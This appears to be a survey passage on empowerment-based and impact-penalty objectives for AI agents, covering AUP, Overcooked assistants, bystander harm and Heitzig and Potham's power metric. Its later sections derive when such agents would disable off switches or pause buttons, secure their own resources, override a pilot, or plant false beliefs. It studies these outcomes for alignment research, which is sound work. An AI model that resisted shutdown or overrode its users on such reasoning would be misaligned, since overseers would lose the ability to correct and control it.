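AUP is also weak against resource gathering, for a similar reason. Suppose a master key lies ten steps away, and the agent can earn its auxiliary rewards only behind the doors that the key opens. The agent could fetch the key at any time, so its attainable values already include most of the value of having it. Each step towards the key raises those values by about 0.4 per cent compared with waiting. With the dissertation's λ of 0.67, the total penalty for the trip is about 0.03, against a task reward of 1.

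The penalty is therefore large when an action permanently opens or closes possibilities, and small when the agent takes something now that it could have taken later. Someone else who needs the key loses it either way. AUP also measures only the agent's abilities, so an agent could block a path that only people use without a penalty, unless one of its auxiliary rewards depended on that path. Turner acknowledges that the dissertation doesn't offer a way to reliably prevent power-seeking.

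### Rewarding a person's options

*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) proposed empowerment as a general guide for robots that interact with people. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws tell a robot to protect humans, obey them and preserve itself. Salge and Polani pursue similar aims by considering the person's empowerment, the robot's empowerment and how the robot responds to human actions. The robot doesn't need an explicit understanding of human language or conventions. Locking someone in a safe room would count against the robot because the person could do less there. The paper's scenarios were proofs of principle.

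Yuqing Du and colleagues then tested the idea with real users in *AvE* ("Assistance via Empowerment", 2020). An assistant that tries to infer a person's goal can fail if its model of the person is wrong. Increasing the person's empowerment can make several options available without the assistant knowing which one the person wants. The empowerment-based assistant did not outperform one that knew the goal.

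Empowerment was too slow to compute exactly, so Du and colleagues used a substitute. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the variance of the final states that random behaviour reaches. Variance can wrongly rank a person with fewer options higher. In a corridor with cells numbered from −10 to 10, a person who can end up only at the two ends, with equal probability, has a variance of 100, while a person who is equally likely to reach any of the 21 cells has a variance of about 37.

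### Learning to help in a kitchen

Myers and colleagues replaced this substitute with a learned estimate. One network represents the likely future given the situation and the actions of both the person and the assistant. A second network leaves out the person's action. Both learn by contrast, distinguishing the future that followed from futures taken from other moments. The assistant's reward is how much better the first representation matches what happens next than the second does, so it is high when the person's action affected the outcome.

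The reward measures effective empowerment, so it is zero if the situation alone determines what the person will do. The measure works better when people with different goals act differently in the same situation.

The main test was Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated partner trained to imitate human players. The table gives the average game reward.

| Kitchen | Myers and colleagues | Reward inference | *AvE* | Random assistant |
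|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method beat the random assistant by 21 to 40 per cent. The other two methods did no better than random or much worse, so beating them is less informative. In one example, the assistant followed its partner's lead by waiting for the partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then adding another, although filling a second, nearly full pot might have produced a meal sooner.

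Myers and colleagues also prove that, over a long enough horizon, the person's average reward is at least (e/β)·√E, where E is the empowerment objective and β measures how reliably the person picks better actions. The proof assumes that every state is reachable and that possible rewards are spread evenly over the states. The bound applies to an average over many possible goals, so a person's reward for a particular goal can fall below it.

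*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to coding assistants. It uses existing text to train a language model to help with the work but leave important decisions to the programmer. This assistant increased simulated programmers' success rate on difficult problems by an average of 192 per cent compared with a model trained on example answers. The researchers also ran a study with 18 people.

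### When helping one person costs another

Yang and colleagues showed experimentally that an assistant that serves one person can reduce what bystanders are able to do. They measured empowerment three steps ahead on five-by-five grids and added it up over each episode.

The harm took several forms. One empowerment-maximising assistant, which could push boxes but not pull them, pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another assistant left a bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there.

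Making an assistant more capable sometimes reduced the harm to bystanders. When empowerment-maximising assistants could move any box from a distance, rather than only adjacent ones, the share of layouts in which they disempowered the bystander fell from 56 to 31 per cent. Yang and colleagues suggest that such an assistant has more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way. It also had little reason to freeze bystanders, because it already modelled them as moving at random.

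The obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the empowerment of both the user and the bystander. Yang and colleagues tried this, weighting the two equally. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and had no significant effect in the rest. However, the user earned significantly less reward. The assistant also has to know what each bystander can do, and someone has to decide how much each person's options count.

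### Power over possible goals

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, make that decision explicit. Their agent plans with a world model that includes how people behave when they have a given goal. It never tries to guess which goal a person actually has. For every possible goal g, it estimates V(s, g), the probability that the person would achieve g from state s, and defines the person's power in bits as

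W(s) = log₂ Σ over g of V(s, g)²

A choice between two certain outcomes gives a power of 1 bit. If the person instead chooses between two coins, and each coin leads to one of two outcomes that the other can't produce, the person can achieve each of the four outcomes with probability ½. The sum of the squared probabilities is then 4 × ¼ = 1, and the power is 0 bits. Empowerment is 1 bit in both cases, because choosing a coin narrows four outcomes to two. Squaring gives reliable options more weight. The estimates also allow for human mistakes, so an option that people can't use well adds little.

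The result depends on the list of goals. If the list has a thousand goals about lamp settings and ten about health, the agent will give most weight to lamps. The successor paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), acknowledges this problem and suggests deriving the goals from the states of the world model. The designer then no longer has to choose the goals directly, but still decides how finely the model divides the world.

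The 2026 paper derives its formulas from axioms about fairness and reliability. Across people, it combines power as

P(s) = −log₂ Σ over people h of 2^(−ξ·Wₕ(s))

where a larger ξ gives more weight to those with the least power. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 to protect a person's last choice between two options. If two people have 1 bit each, the sum is ½ + ½ = 1. Reducing one of them to 0 bits makes that person's term 1 by itself, so no gain for the other can compensate.

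With three people this protection fails. The sum starts at 1.5. If one person drops to 0 bits while the other two rise to 3 bits each, the sum becomes 1 + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1.25, which the agent prefers. A result in the 2026 paper implies that protecting one person's last choice against gains by k others requires ξ of at least log₂(k + 1). For a million others, that is about 20, which would make the agent give almost all weight to the people with the least power.

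Further terms make the agent averse to large swings in power over time and to uncertainty. The agent maximises the result only softly, so it usually picks the best-rated action but sometimes picks others. Heitzig and Potham chose this because they expect the world model to contain errors and the formula to miss some aspects of power, which full maximisation could push to extremes. With their 2025 settings, an action with half the expected loss of another is 32 times as likely. But an agent that chose between two such actions 100 times would have about a 95 per cent chance of taking the worse one at least once, which is serious if that action can't be undone.

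### What the objective would make an agent do

An agent that maximises ordinary empowerment would offer a person as many options as possible. Heitzig and Potham derive from their formulas that their agent would stop adding options when more would cause too many mistakes. For a person with rationality β, the best number of options is about e^β − 1, or about 19 when β = 3.

The agent would also ask people to confirm commands. If people give the wrong command one time in ten and discount each step by 1 per cent, asking once raises their discounted chance of getting what they want from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking a second time lowers that chance, because the extra delay outweighs the gain in accuracy. The agent would make binding promises about its behaviour, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. It would usually divide resources equally.

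The formulas also permit undesirable behaviour. Heitzig and Potham note that the agent might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them to coordinate. It might also gain more power than the people it serves, for instance by doing research that only it can understand.

The only experiment, in the 2025 paper, put one robot and one person on a small grid, where a locked door separated the person from most of the space. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. This shows that the objective can produce multi-step help, but the experiment didn't test how the robot would divide power between people or respond to an off switch.

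### Whether people want options

Jacob Cannell argued in an online debate that an agent could serve people well by maximising their empowerment alone, at least in the long run. He reasoned that power will help people get whatever they come to value, so the agent needn't know their values in advance. For short-term wishes, he proposed that the agent learn human values directly.

Cannell's critics replied that people often give up options on purpose, as when a tourist takes a submarine trip or a protester has friends tie him to a tree. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who have a child and then can't travel as freely. An agent that cared only about these people's options would try to stop them. One critic added that the agent might also make a person hungrier for power, because a power-hungry person would accumulate more of it. Cannell answered that a superhuman agent could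 do better by creating wealth for the person directly, but the agent could do both.

The dispute also concerned an experiment by Du and colleagues, in which an assistant helped a pilot land a simulated spacecraft. When empowerment had too much weight in the assistant's reward, it overrode the pilot and hovered, because a craft in the air can go to more places than one on the ground. Cannell blamed the short horizon. He argued that landing safely would be the more empowering choice if fuel were limited and the pilot had years of life ahead after landing.

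A longer horizon would fix the spacecraft example, but it doesn't determine when the agent should let a person spend their savings. If money in the bank always gives more options than a good meal, an agent that replans every day will advise against the meal every day. Cannell accepted that pure empowerment favours saving and suggested adjusting the discount rate or adding learned values. Learning values brings back the problem of inferring what people want, which the approach was supposed to avoid.

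The two sides disagreed most about a person who, after a very long life, wants to die. Both expected an empowerment maximiser to object. Cannell thought any well-aligned agent would object too, while his critics thought the person should decide.

Heitzig and Potham's measure handles part of this problem. Their V(s, g) takes the agent's own behaviour into account, so a copilot that would never let the pilot land can't count landing as something the pilot is able to achieve. The agent therefore has a reason to obey eventually, though it may delay carrying out an irreversible command.

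### An instruction to shut down

The full AUP agent left the off switch alone in its gridworld, but AUP only subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward. An agent could still resist shutdown if its task reward were large enough to outweigh the penalty.

An agent that maximises one person's empowerment has a different reason to resist shutdown, namely that the person may need its help. Suppose a person can reach 100 outcomes with the agent's help and 10 without it. A working off switch lets the person choose between these two sets, for a total of 110 outcomes. This raises empowerment from ln 100 ≈ 4.61 nats to ln 110 ≈ 4.70, but using the switch permanently lowers it to ln 10 ≈ 2.30. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent scores higher by disabling the switch if it expects the person to use it more often than about once in 2,400 steps.

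Heitzig and Potham find a milder version of this in their own objective. They gave a hypothetical agent control over its own pause and destroy buttons. In most cases, the agent would disable the destroy button and leave the pause button working. But in a simulation where the person had 100 bits of power with the agent's help and 90 without it, the agent also disabled the pause button if it expected the person to press it in more than about one step in eleven. When both power levels are high, the threshold is roughly one divided by the number of bits the person loses during a pause, so a loss of 50 bits would lower it to about one step in fifty.

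An agent with this objective would also protect its own power supply, computers and access to systems, because people lose options when it can't work. It therefore still has an instrumental motive to seek power, even though the objective gives its own options no value. Heitzig and Potham suggest having the agent plan as if it might break down or become corrupted at any time. That would discourage it from making people dependent on it, because dependent people would lose more when it stops.

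*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a more direct solution. Its agent has five objectives, ranked so that no amount of a lower one can outweigh a higher one. Deference to people comes first, followed by keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness, a form of AUP, and the task. Any agents it builds must also obey shutdown commands. Heitzig and Potham want deference to follow from human power instead of requiring a separate rule. By their own calculation, though, an agent that derives its deference this way becomes less willing to be paused as it becomes more useful.
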